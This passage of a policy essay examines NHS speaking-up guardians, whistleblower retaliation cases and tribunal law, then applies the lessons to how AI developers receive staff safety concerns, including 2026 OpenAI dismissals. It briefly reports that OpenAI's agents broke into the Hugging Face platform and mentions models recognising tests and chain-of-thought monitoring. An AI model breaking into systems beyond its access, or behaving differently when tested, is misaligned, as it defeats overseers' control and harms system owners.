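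Divided time was also a problem in the national role. Dame Eileen Sills, the first National Guardian, resigned in March 2016 after about two months, saying that she could not combine the post with her job as a chief nurse in London. Many local guardians would later give the same reason for leaving, although people sometimes take her resignation as a sign of political interference.

### Access to leaders and the cost of using it

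In the 2023 survey, 92% of guardians had direct access to their chief executive and 83% to the non-executive director responsible for speaking up. Fewer, 78%, said they had sufficient access to the board, down from 83% in the previous survey.

A guardian with access to the board may still be unable to speak frankly. Olympia's guardian presented a report to the board every quarter, in public. One director described trying to be honest without "sensationalising or overly sanitising" the problems. The researchers watched one of these meetings and thought it erred towards sanitising. Board members were polite and asked few hard questions, and the guardian attended almost no other meetings, partly to protect her independence. Regular private meetings with non-executive directors, without the chief executive, would have given her a better chance to say what was wrong.

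Guardians who challenge leaders more often may suffer for it. At Concord and a trust called Albany, guardians sometimes had to upset existing relationships to get concerns dealt with, and both described symptoms close to burnout. Another guardian told Jones and colleagues about bullying by other staff, an unsupportive director and a reputation as a "troublemaker", and no longer felt able to continue.

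*Listening to Guardians* contains similar accounts. One guardian wrote, "If I challenge I am shot down and belittled". The National Guardian's Office added that, in extreme cases, it had heard of guardians feeling victimised for doing their job effectively. These accounts are anonymous and untested, but they describe the conflict that the design makes likely.

Support calls to the National Guardian's Office offer some evidence of how often guardians run into trouble. The office handled 184 calls between April 2025 and March 2026. According to its final annual report, 37.2% came from guardians seeking support in their role, often because they had too little time or weak backing from leaders. Another 6.4% concerned detriment, and the rest were about particular cases, what the role involved, or wellbeing.

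These percentages cannot be shares of all 184 calls, because no whole number of calls gives those figures. They fit a total of 156, which would mean 58 calls about support in the role and 10 about detriment. The report does not explain the difference or say whether the detriment happened to guardians or to workers they were helping. It therefore does not show that 6.4% of guardians suffer detriment, or that only a dozen do.

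The work is also hard on guardians who face no retaliation. In 2023, 44% said it had reduced their health and wellbeing, although 78% would recommend it to a friend. By 2025, nine in ten would recommend it, but guardians wanted stronger authority to challenge poor practice. Patient Safety Learning's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) describes a wellbeing survey in which guardians felt privileged to do the work but often called it "lonely" and "vulnerable". It recommends supervision from outside the organisation, because a guardian may not feel safe discussing a hostile executive with her manager.

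The NHS contract gives guardians little security. A trust could force one out and still meet its duty to have a guardian by appointing another. The guardian who was forced out would have the same legal remedies as any other worker who suffers for speaking up. Guardians need better protection because their job involves raising concerns that upset powerful people.

### Guardians from outside firms

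Some trusts hire a guardian from an outside firm instead. For example, The Guardian Service (2026) provides guardians to University Hospitals Sussex. It sends monthly figures to the trust, and a longer report on themes every six months.

A guardian contracted from an outside firm has no ward job competing for her time, and no manager at the trust appraises her. If the firm has many clients, a dispute with one chief executive need not end her career. Staff may also find it easier to trust someone who will never sit on a promotion panel.

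But the trust is still the customer and can decline to renew the contract, so the firm has a reason to avoid upsetting it. An outsider may also take longer to learn which managers can solve a problem. Jones and colleagues found that guardians with inside knowledge used it well, picking up useful information in informal conversations.

There is little evidence on which arrangement works better. The final annual report from the National Guardian's Office counts guardians by type of organisation, but not by who employs them. Even if it did, comparing case numbers would not show which arrangement is better, since a trust might hire an outside firm because staff distrust its managers. The terms of the contract probably matter more than the choice between an employee and a contractor. A three-year contract that only the non-executive directors can end would give an outside guardian more independence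 than one that the head of human resources renews every year.

### The national office and its closure

Guardians who met resistance could turn to the National Guardian's Office, but it could not make a trust do anything, whether that was giving a guardian more time, protecting a guardian from dismissal or acting on a recommendation. It could train guardians, advise them in confidence, collect their figures, publish reviews and talk to boards. It was also a "prescribed person" under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, so workers who reported concerns to it could have legal protection. Its budget for 2025/26 was about £1.65 million, or less than £1,100 for each registered guardian.

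Like the guardians it supported, the office depended on organisations that it might have needed to criticise. NHS England and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) paid for it, and their senior representatives sat on the board that oversaw its work, under an independent chair. The consultancy James and West notes that the office was legally part of the CQC, which raised questions about its independence.

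The government decided to close the office after Dr Penny Dash's review of patient safety organisations, published in July 2025. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, the review recommended that healthcare providers take over the office's responsibilities and that NHS England run the related national activities alongside its other work on staff voice. The CQC would check whether each organisation's arrangements were effective. Dash was by then chair of NHS England, which would gain most of the national functions.

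The case for the change was reasonable. Both the office and NHS England issued policy and guidance on speaking up, and leaders could treat the subject as the office's business rather than their own. Many respondents to NHS England's consultation felt that the office's reviews had not yet had their intended impact. A body with authority over trusts might get more done than one that could only advise them.

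The office closed on 30 June 2026. Its main functions changed as follows:

| Function | Before | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of guardians | Kept by the office | Closed; each organisation names its guardians on its website |
| Training | Initial and yearly refresher courses required | Initial course required; any refresher optional |
| Reviews of speaking up | Published by the office | Stopped; NHS England shares themes from other sources |
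| Case figures | All guardians | Trusts and integrated care boards only, during 2026/27 |
| Confidential advice to guardians | From the office | From NHS England |
| Independent psychological support | National scheme | National scheme ends on 31 December 2026; employers then responsible |

The change to the case figures is a considerable loss. In March 2026, only about a third of registered guardians worked in trusts or in integrated care boards, which plan local health services. For now, nobody will collect national figures from the organisations where the rest work.

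Critics mainly object that guardians may be less willing to ask NHS England for help. A guardian seeking advice about a chief executive who keeps ignoring a safety concern could once call a small office whose staff had no authority over the trust. Now she must call the organisation that oversees the trust's performance, and she may worry that asking for advice will trigger an intervention. If the chief executive learned of the call, he might see it as a report to the authorities. Some people raised this objection in the consultation, while others welcomed the extra authority that NHS England would bring.

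NHS England says it will keep the staff who advise guardians suitably separate from those who handle disclosures made to it as a prescribed body. That should help, but guardians will have to take the separation on trust because they cannot see inside the organisation. The arrangement may also change, since NHS England is due to transfer to the Department of Health and Social Care. Guardians would then be seeking advice from a government department whose ministers have to defend the NHS's record.

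The new arrangements also send guardians back to their employers for help. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support* encourages them to take problems first to their executive and non-executive leads, or to the board's chair or senior independent director. This is sensible when one manager is being difficult, but not when the whole leadership is. In that case, a guardian can go to NHS England or the CQC.

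It is too early to know whether the critics are right. A fall in support calls would be a useful early sign that they are, although it could also mean that guardians were getting better help at work. A survey asking guardians whether they had wanted advice but decided not to call would be more informative.

### Choosing a recipient at an AI developer

AI developers have the same problem with independence, and two others that are less serious in hospitals. The recipient needs to understand a difficult technical dispute and may need permission to see secret material. The main options have different strengths:

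| Recipient | Independence from release decisions | Technical understanding | Access to secret material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, as at OpenAI | Moderate | Usually needs expert help | Good, if executives permit it |
| Safety executive, as at Anthropic | Low | High | High |
| Ombudsperson on the staff | Low to moderate | Usually low | Varies |
| Officer appointed by the board | Moderate to high | Depends on the appointment | High, if the board insists |
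| Outside body | High, if its funding is secure | Depends on its staff | Low without an agreement |

OpenAI's Compliance staff do not build models, so they are unlikely to be defending their own technical work. But they work for the company whose decisions they may need to question. They also rely on subject experts, so they should always consult at least one who had no part in the disputed work and does not report to anyone who did.

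**A safety executive.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to understand a report and can see the relevant evidence. But the officer also helps approve the company's risk assessments, so a researcher who reports a missing step in one may be reporting it to someone who approved it. The director of nursing who was also the guardian was in much the same position.

Anthropic offers other recipients, including a board member, which makes this less of a problem. Some NHS organisations similarly have teams of guardians, and a member of one team said, "People approach who they prefer". But staff need to know that choosing someone other than the officer is normal, or the choice may look like an accusation.

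An executive is also likely to be short of time when it matters most. If a company of 3,000 people had about 13 safety cases a year, as the NHS rate suggests, and each took ten working days to understand and follow up, the cases would take 130 days, more than half of one person's working year. Many would probably arrive just before a release, when the executive responsible for the safety assessment would be busiest. The company should give somebody protected time for this work rather than assume an executive can fit it in.

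An **ombudsperson** hears complaints in confidence and helps resolve them, usually without the power to decide anything. Of all the options, this is the closest to an NHS guardian. An ombudsperson could be very useful to an employee who is unsure whether to report something or is afraid of her manager. But one whom the chief executive appoints and can dismiss would have the guardian's main weakness, and would probably know less about AI than most guardians know about hospitals.

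A board could appoint an officer with technical experience to receive concerns and give that person no other job. The officer should have no role in building models or approving releases, and should be able to meet directors without executives present. The board should also provide a budget for outside experts, so that the officer can check the head of research's work without needing that person's permission.

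Only the board should be able to dismiss the officer or set the officer's pay. European data protection law gives similar protection to data protection officers, who check how organisations handle personal information. Their employers may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job, and they report directly to the highest level of management. A non-renewable term of perhaps four years would also remove the officer's temptation to please directors towards the end of the term.

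The officer should receive a salary in cash, not shares. If an officer held $3 million in shares and a delayed release cut the company's value by 5%, backing the delay would cost the officer $150,000. That could affect the officer's judgement, even if the officer believed otherwise, and a company can easily avoid the problem.

The board may be less independent than it looks, because directors often hold shares and the chief executive is usually a director. Anthropic could let the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, appoint the officer, or at least require their consent before the board dismisses one. Other developers could give this power to a committee of directors who are neither executives nor large shareholders.

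An independent organisation could receive concerns from staff at several developers, as the Right to Warn signatories wanted. The companies could not dismiss its staff, and it might notice when employees of different companies reported the same problem. But if it relied on voluntary payments from developers, they could threaten to withdraw the money, and if it had no powers, they could ignore its advice. The National Guardian's Office had both weaknesses. Developers could instead commit several years' funding in advance and agree to answer the organisation's questions by a fixed date.

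Access would be harder to arrange. A company has good reasons not to send details of an unreleased model to outsiders, since a leak could help rivals or people who want to misuse it. But outside experts could assess most concerns without a copy of the model. They could undergo the same background checks as staff, sign a confidentiality agreement, and examine test results on the company's premises. The agreement should let them tell the board, and any public authority entitled to the information, if the company refused to show them something.

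A more difficult problem is that the people who know enough to judge an alignment concern usually have some connection with the developers. Many have worked for one, hope to, or have close friends there. A strict ban on such connections could leave only people who can't follow the argument. It would be better to require experts to declare their interests, to exclude anyone who worked on the disputed model, and to ask two experts for separate opinions when the stakes are high.

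The same person does not have to supply both independence and expertise. It takes expert knowledge to judge whether a model has recognised a test, but much less to see that nobody has answered a researcher's question about it. A researcher could send her full evidence to the board's officer and a short notice to the outside body, saying only that she had raised a serious concern about a forthcoming release. The outside body could then ask the board what had happened to the concern, without learning any technical secrets. If the officer had dropped it, somebody whom the company could not dismiss would still know about it.

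An outside body that advises employees in confidence should also be separate from any regulator that can punish the company. Employees with early doubts may not ask for advice if everyone they can talk to is obliged to act on what they hear.

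## What happened to NHS staff who spoke up

Guardians recorded detriment in 475 of the 18,113 cases they received between April and September 2025, or 2.6%, according to the final report of the National Guardian's Office. The office had earlier reported rates of 3% for 2024/25 and 4% for 2022/23. In a foreword to its 2024/25 report, the health minister called the rate "low and stable" and took it as a sign of progress.

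The one-in-forty figure doesn't measure the chance that speaking up leads to harm. If it did, many people with a serious concern might accept the risk.

### What the 2.6% leaves out

A guardian logs a case when someone makes contact. The person's managers may not yet know about the concern, so they have had no chance to retaliate. The guardian records later harm, as a separate case, only if the person comes back to report it. Suppose 1,000 workers go to a guardian, 100 of them later suffer for it, and 27 of those return to say so. The guardian will have logged 1,027 cases, 27 of them (2.6%) involving detriment, although 10% of the workers suffered it.

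People who have resigned, lost their jobs or stopped trusting the guardian are unlikely to return, as are temporary workers who have lost shifts. Fear of losing shifts was temporary workers' biggest barrier to speaking up, according to the National Guardian's Office. The figures also omit everyone who took a concern straight to a manager, director or regulator and never told a guardian what happened next.

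There are errors in the other direction too. Guardians record what workers tell them, so some of the 475 may be wrong about why they missed a promotion. Others first spoke up to a manager, so their original reports are missing from the total of 18,113. The figure is best read as a count of how often someone told a guardian that speaking up had led to harm, which was about 80 times a month.

Surveys of doctors give much higher numbers, but they mostly measure fear. ITV News' *Following Lucy Letby, 71% of doctors say whistleblowing damages careers* (2023) reports a poll by the hospital doctors' union HCSA. The Independent reported that in a 2024 British Medical Association (BMA) survey of 1,578 doctors, 26% would not feel confident raising concerns about patient care, up from 10% of about 7,900 in 2018. *Senior doctors fear speaking up at hospital under patient safety investigation* (Wilkinson,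 2026) covers Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, where a review is examining a surgeon's treatment of children. Senior doctors there said they had feared for their careers or thought nothing would be done.

Such widespread fear may be exaggerated, but it does damage either way. The Jersey Evening Post reported BMA data in which nearly 60% of the doctors who responded had raised a patient safety concern within the past year. The NHS could hardly function if most of them had lost their careers over it. The real rate of harm is probably well above 2.6% but well below what the worst stories suggest, and it surely varies with the seriousness of the concern and the seniority of the person it embarrasses. Individual cases show how the harm happens, though they can't establish the rate.

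### The hunt for a letter-writer at West Suffolk

In January 2018, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) gave West Suffolk Hospital its highest rating and praised its leaders. The following year, those leaders asked consultants for their fingerprints. *West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021) describes these events, based on documents and interviews with about 45 of the trust's staff.

In November 2017, a consultant anaesthetist with back pain injected himself with drugs while he was responsible for an anaesthetised patient. The trust's medical director and workforce director learned of this in March 2018, met him once and let him carry on working without restrictions. Several senior anaesthetists thought he should stop treating patients, for their sake and his own, until an investigation had finished. One of them, whom Outram calls Dr C, raised this concern with the medical director, the chief executive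 and the General Medical Council (GMC). On 27 July she emailed the trust's chair and marked the message "In Confidence".

The chair passed the email to the chief executive without asking Dr C. Four days later, the chief executive and the workforce director held a meeting that Dr C believed was about her concern. They used it to raise complaints about her conduct that nobody had previously mentioned to her.

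In October she tried again, through a non-executive director who took her seriously. He wanted to establish what had happened at that meeting and commissioned an outside investigator. But the investigator's terms required him to decide whether the executives had reasonable grounds for their worries about Dr C, not whether those worries were true. A colleague made allegations under a promise of anonymity, and nobody put them to her. She offered to sign an agreement about her future behaviour, but in March 2019 the trust opened formal disciplinary proceedings.

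Meanwhile, someone had written anonymously to a patient's widower, alleging that the hospital had covered up the self-injection. The executives thought the letter was malicious and set out to find its author. They assumed that the writer had looked up the address in the patient's electronic record, although there were also paper records, and anyone could use the computers in the operating theatres without a personal login. Investigators found that 201 people had opened the electronic record. They cut the list to 131 and then to seven, by a process that none of them could later explain to Outram.

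The investigators asked for fingerprints and handwriting samples, and warned those who refused to give fingerprints that failing to explain why could count as evidence against them. Three of the last four consultants under suspicion had raised concerns about the self-injection. The trust eventually added the letter to the allegations against Dr C, but Outram did not believe that Dr C had written it.

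The disciplinary case ran for about 20 months before the trust dropped it. Its investigator interviewed 25 witnesses the trust had nominated but only six of the 19 Dr C had proposed. Dr C was off sick for about eight months in all.

West Suffolk had a trained guardian throughout. Neither the doctors nor any of the directors consulted him, so nothing that happened to Dr C could have reached the national detriment figures. West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's later *Response to independent review findings* included an apology and mentioned the appointment of two new guardians, but they would not have helped if the executives had failed to consult them too. Going outside the trust did help. Two members of staff went to the national NHS bodies and the CQC, and inspectors then cut the hospital's leadership rating by two grades. The chair resigned after the review came out, taking "personal accountability",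 according to Bury Mercury's *West Suffolk Hospital trust chair resigns*.

### A disputed technique in Portsmouth

In the case of Jasna Macanovic, a kidney specialist in Portsmouth, the guardian did know. *Dr J Macanovic v Portsmouth NHS Hospitals Trust*, the Employment Tribunal's judgment after a hearing in late 2021, sets out the events.

In September 2016 Macanovic objected to "buttonholing", in which dialysis patients put a blunt needle into the same hole each time. Doctors accept the technique where surgeons have joined an artery to a vein using the patient's own tissue, but her unit was also using it on artificial grafts, which can tear and leak. Macanovic wrote that of 14 patients using it on grafts, two had died and two had developed serious complications. The technique's supporters denied that it had caused the deaths and pointed out that patients found it less painful.

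This case is closer to a typical alignment concern than the faulty infusion pump was. The numbers were small, competent specialists interpreted them differently, and the technique's supporters had a reputation to protect. When the CQC asked the trust about it, one of the leading supporters drafted the reply, which satisfied the CQC. The head of the unit then refused to let the other consultants see the CQC's full letter, on the grounds that they would dispute it. An outside review in October 2017 concluded that the unit should not use the technique routinely on grafts, but could continue, with safeguards, for patients who strongly wanted it.

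By then Macanovic had reported colleagues to the GMC. The head of the unit read her eight-page referral aloud at a consultants' meeting while she sat there. At a mediation session, colleagues pressed her hard to withdraw it. She refused, and the medical director barred her from consultants' meetings and told her to avoid informal discussion of buttonholing.

In August 2017 she met the chief executive and the chair, with the guardian present, and told them that the disciplinary investigation into her was victimisation. The chief executive promised a separate inquiry into her complaint of bullying. He later changed his mind, but nobody told her, and the disciplinary case went ahead.

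In January 2018 the GMC finished its inquiry. It accepted that she had genuinely believed patients were at risk and concluded that, given that belief, she would have deserved criticism for keeping quiet. Within days the trust called her to a disciplinary hearing. Managers offered her a good reference if she resigned. She refused, and the trust dismissed her in March. The dismissal letter included the GMC referral among its findings against her. More than five years after her first objection, the tribunal ruled that she had lost her job for making protected disclosures.

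### How a concern becomes a conduct case

Dr C and Macanovic raised very different concerns, but managers responded to both in much the same way. A serious report usually criticises people, which upsets them and causes real tension in the department. Managers see that tension as a separate problem, with the reporter as the common factor, and open a process to deal with her behaviour. The process has its own investigator, terms and allegations, and doesn't cover the original concern. Months later, a director who played no part in the dispute receives a thick file that portrays her as a difficult colleague.

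*100 voices*, a collection of case studies from the National Guardian's Office, describes a prescriber at an unnamed organisation who made a protected disclosure about unsafe changes to prescribing through the Freedom to Speak Up process. Within hours, incident reports appeared alleging that patients had come to harm. The organisation later suspended the prescriber and made a referral to the professional regulator, which found no case to answer. An outside investigation confirmed the original concerns, but by then the prescriber had post-traumatic stress disorder and managers were saying that a return to the team was untenable.

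Employment tribunals have found deliberate efforts to remove NHS staff who raised concerns, including a chief executive. Linda Fairhall, a senior district nurse with 38 years' experience, according to Personnel Today, told managers that she wanted to use the formal whistleblowing procedure. Her trust suspended her and then dismissed her for misconduct. According to Nelsons' *EAT Rule In Favour Of A Nurse Who Was Unfairly Dismissed*, the tribunal concluded that several people had taken part in a process designed to get rid of her. In February 2025, the Employment Tribunal found in *Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust and another* that senior figures had formed a group called "Project Countess" to force out the hospital's chief executive, Susan Gilby, after she raised concerns about its chair.

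But managers can retaliate without plotting to. Outram did not doubt that West Suffolk's executives sincerely believed Dr C was out to undermine the medical director. They had heard her criticise him before, so they took her email as more of the same and never asked whether this criticism was right. Managers who think of retaliation as deliberate revenge will not recognise it in a decision like this, so telling them not to retaliate will have little effect.

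Staff who speak up can also lose work without any disciplinary case. The orthopaedic surgeon Shyam Kumar was one of the specialists who advised the CQC on inspections, and he repeatedly raised safety concerns with it. The CQC, a regulator that NHS staff are meant to be able to turn to, stopped using him. A tribunal found that his disclosures had a "material influence" on that decision, according to BMA's *Whistleblower wins case against regulator*. To its credit, the CQC commissioned a barrister to examine what it had done and published her report unedited in *Listening, learning, responding to concerns*.

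Once an employer has a separate file on the conduct of someone who raised a concern, it becomes hard to prove that she was punished for raising it. The legal question is what motivated the decision-maker, who can truthfully say that she was looking at complaints about behaviour. Portsmouth made the link easy for the tribunal to find by mentioning the GMC referral in the dismissal letter, which a more careful employer would have left out. In Gilby's case, favourable appraisals, emails and phone messages had disappeared, and the tribunal held their unexplained absence against the trust. The cases that staff win are therefore likely to involve unusually careless employers, and there may be others in which staff were punished for speaking up but nobody left any evidence.

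### What the law can repair

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 works by adding rights to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Someone who brings a claim must first show that she made a protected disclosure. For a patient safety concern, this means that she reasonably believed there was a danger to health and safety and that reporting it was in the public interest. She doesn't have to have been right. She then needs a link between the disclosure and what happened to her, and the strength of the link depends on the harm:

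| | Dismissal | Other detriment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Employees | All workers, a wider group |
| Necessary link | The disclosure was the main reason | The disclosure had a material influence |
| Time limit in Macanovic's case | Three months | Three months from the act, or from the last in a series of similar acts |

An employer can lose a detriment claim and defeat a dismissal claim over the same events if the disclosure influenced the decision but was not the main reason for it.

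A worker who reasonably waits for the internal process to finish may lose part of her case because the deadline for bringing a claim can pass in the meantime. Macanovic made her claim in January 2018, before her dismissal, but eight of the detriments on her list, including the reading of her referral and her exclusion from meetings, were already potentially out of time unless she could show that they belonged to a series. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a longer limit of six months, which should help.

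The remedy is money that arrives late, except for a rarely granted order that can keep a dismissed employee's pay going until the hearing. Chris Day's case is the extreme example. As a junior doctor in London in January 2014, he raised concerns about medical cover on a night shift. He brought his claim that October, but it did not reach a full hearing until October 2018, mainly because of a dispute over whether the national body that arranged his training counted as his employer. Day won that point in the Court of Appeal, which strengthened the position of other junior doctors. He crowdfunded the case from then on.

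Day settled after giving evidence and received no money. The agreed statement said that he had raised his concerns in good faith, but also that the tribunal was likely to find that nobody had punished him for it. Day later said that the trust had threatened him with its legal costs. The trust denied this. It said its lawyers had told Day's lawyers that costs would be an issue if the tribunal found his evidence untruthful, but only because his side had asked.

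Day sued again over the trust's public statements about the settlement. In August 2025, more than eleven years after the night shift, the Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed his appeal in *Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025). It held, contrary to the lower tribunal, that the law covered his claim even though he had left the trust years before. He lost because his disclosures had not materially influenced what the trust said. His case is good evidence of how long and costly these disputes can be, but much weaker evidence of detriment, because no tribunal has found that the trust retaliated against him.

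Awards vary widely. The Employment Tribunal's *Dr S Kumar v The Care Quality Commission* records that Kumar got £23,000 for injury to feelings. Local Government Lawyer's *Employment Tribunal awards whistleblowing doctor £857,000* reports that Kevin Beatt, a heart specialist dismissed by a Croydon trust, got more than £857,000. Gilby got £1.4 million, which the BMA called one of the largest payments ever to a former NHS employee. Patient Safety Learning's *Trust spent £680k in failed attempt to fight whistleblower* reports that Portsmouth's total bill was about £680,000, including £460,000 for lawyers, roughly twice Macanovic's compensation. Few employees could match that spending, and some have no lawyer at all. In the Employment Tribunal's *Williams v University Hospital Southampton NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), Esma Williams represented herself for five days against a trust with a barrister.

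Famous cases like these don't show a typical claimant's chances. Journalists prefer to report victories and large awards, and claims that settle end without a ruling on whether retaliation took place.

### When the employer has a point

Employers win some of these cases, and sometimes the facts justify it. In 2023 an employment tribunal unanimously rejected the detriment claims of Martyn Pitman, an obstetrician who had worked for Hampshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust for 20 years (*Mr M Pitman v Hampshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*). The BMA had called his dismissal unacceptable. The trust welcomed the ruling but said it would rather not have been at a tribunal.

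Employers usually argue that they objected to how someone raised a concern, not to the concern itself. The law allows this defence if the two are genuinely separable, and the Macanovic judgment reviews several cases in which they were. A teacher hacked into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, and the courts held that the school had disciplined him for the hacking. An AI researcher who broke into a restricted system to demonstrate a flaw would have the same difficulty under British law. Ms Idu, a consultant in Ipswich, sent accusations about colleagues to large numbers of people, often inaccurately, and ignored requests to send them to her manager. Her trust had thanked her for her concerns and investigated them, and the tribunal accepted that it had dismissed her for her behaviour.

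Neither Macanovic nor Dr C was blameless. Macanovic apologised for accusing a colleague of lying, and the tribunal described her as "never an easy colleague". The allegations against Dr C included sending friends a message about enjoying making the executives suffer. An employer also has to consider the feelings and careers of colleagues. Several of the trust's witnesses in the Macanovic case were in tears about events that were years old.

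Still, some of the people who report concerns are likely to be difficult. People who hate conflict usually drop a concern after the first refusal, so those who take it to the chief executive and then to a regulator tend to be stubborn. Being ignored for a year may also make them more irritable. A reporter's bad temper is therefore poor evidence that her concern is wrong, and may partly result from how managers handled it.

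The tribunal rejected Portsmouth's defence, relying on details that any employer could check for itself. Colleagues complained formally about Macanovic's behaviour at the meetings only months later, when the dispute had come to a head. Tempers had risen on both sides, but only she faced disciplinary action. The trust departed from its own procedures. It also kept offering her a good reference, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that her conduct was intolerable.

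### Reviewing a case before the punishment

Both trusts already had rules against what they did. West Suffolk's policy required it to keep speaking up separate from disciplinary action. Portsmouth's required managers to consult staff representatives before sending a case to a disciplinary hearing. The two representatives couldn't attend on the chosen day, and the managers met without them but with the investigators present. Portsmouth also assigned a non-executive director to support Macanovic, but the director never contacted her, Personnel Today reported. Nobody in either trust had both the duty to check whether the disciplinary process was linked to speaking up and the power to stop it.

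After upholding the prescriber's grievance, the organisation in the *100 voices* case study began testing stronger protections, which it calls "break-glass" safeguards. Before any disciplinary, investigatory or human resources process goes ahead, someone has to establish whether the person facing it has made a protected disclosure and consider any disclosure fully. Managers complete a checklist on the risk of detriment, and can pause or reconsider a process that may be causing it. A subgroup with a non-executive director, human resources staff and guardians reviews every formally reported case of detriment. This is the right idea, but the National Guardian's Office account includes no results yet, and it doesn't make clear who can overrule an executive determined to proceed.

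National reform proposals have mostly addressed problems other than protecting staff from imminent dismissal. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) gives conditional support to regulating NHS managers and to a legal duty to investigate concerns. A duty to investigate would have made it harder to lose sight of Dr C's original concern, and regulation might make managers think about their own careers before damaging someone else's, but neither would stop a dismissal that was about to happen.

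An independent review before dismissal could protect staff who speak up. An outside opinion alone would not be enough, because West Suffolk had one and its narrow terms made matters worse for Dr C. The reviewer should have to answer the questions on which Portsmouth fell short: whether the complaints about conduct came before or after the person raised the concern, whether anyone has properly investigated the concern, whether others who behaved similarly were treated the same way, and whether the employer has followed its own rules. If the answers show a problem, the reviewer should be able to pause the process until the board has considered the case.

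Employers will rightly object that some staff would make a report just to delay a deserved dismissal. But a two-week review would delay it by only two weeks, and would give the employer much better evidence if the case reached a tribunal. If a review cost £15,000, Portsmouth could have paid for 45 with what it spent on Macanovic's case. If someone may be an immediate danger to patients, the trust could take them off clinical work on full pay and start the review the same day.

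The review also has to come early enough. By the time Portsmouth dismissed Macanovic, she had been out of consultants' meetings for eight months and her colleagues had grown used to working without her. Dismissal should trigger a review, and so should suspension, new restrictions, a referral to a regulator or a decision to stop offering someone shifts.

When a report is confidential, human resources may not know that the person it is about to suspend has been to the guardian, and the guardian can't ask for a review without revealing it. The simplest solution is to review every proposed dismissal or suspension in the group of staff most likely to raise safety concerns, whether or not anyone in it has made a report. That would be a lot of work in a hospital with thousands of clinicians, but an AI developer with a few hundred safety researchers would have only a handful of cases a year.

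## Dismissals, resignations and contracts at AI developers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The employees say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. In the NHS cases, a tribunal or an outside reviewer eventually read the documents and decided what had happened. By the end of October, nobody independent had done so for the OpenAI dismissals.

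### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. The three had different jobs:

- **Tomek Korbak** studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR when the evaluator investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July.
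- **Mikita Balesni** worked on alignment evaluations and on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. He too had a part in the Hugging Face investigation.
- **Jasmine Wang** co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. An open letter calling for this gathered over a thousand signatures from AI company staff in July, 394 of them from OpenAI.

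OpenAI's first statement said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. The company later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what they were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported in September on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor.

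Their defences differ. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he was working on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang's case has little to do with outside researchers. She had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

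OpenAI's public explanation also differs from what they say it told them in private. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

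OpenAI replied to the letter on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI cited a "thorough investigation" that had found violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

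That agreement is slightly awkward for OpenAI. One of the recommendations was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and there would be little need for this if the rules were already clear. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI had clear rules on handling documents but vague ones on talking to evaluators. In that case, it matters a great deal which rules the three broke.

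### What outsiders don't know

The biggest gap is what information the three shared, which OpenAI had not disclosed by early October. It had not named any recipients either. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Most employers would have dismissed the three if they gave outsiders details that would help a rival or a hacker, but dismissal would be hard to justify if they told METR which team ran a server that METR was already investigating.

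A later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), adds some ambiguous evidence. OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that had examined the Hugging Face incident with METR. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

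People who handle secrets often use disappearing messages so that a stolen phone reveals less, but people who leak secrets use them too. Using the setting is therefore not evidence of which the researchers were doing. If the messages are gone, the researchers have lost the best evidence in their favour, along with any evidence against them.

It's also unclear how far this tested OpenAI's escalation channel. The letter mentions no report to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look, but they seem to have done this mostly through their ordinary jobs, which is how OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns. An employee who raises a concern this way may leave no record of it, which makes it harder to show later that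 the company punished her for raising it.

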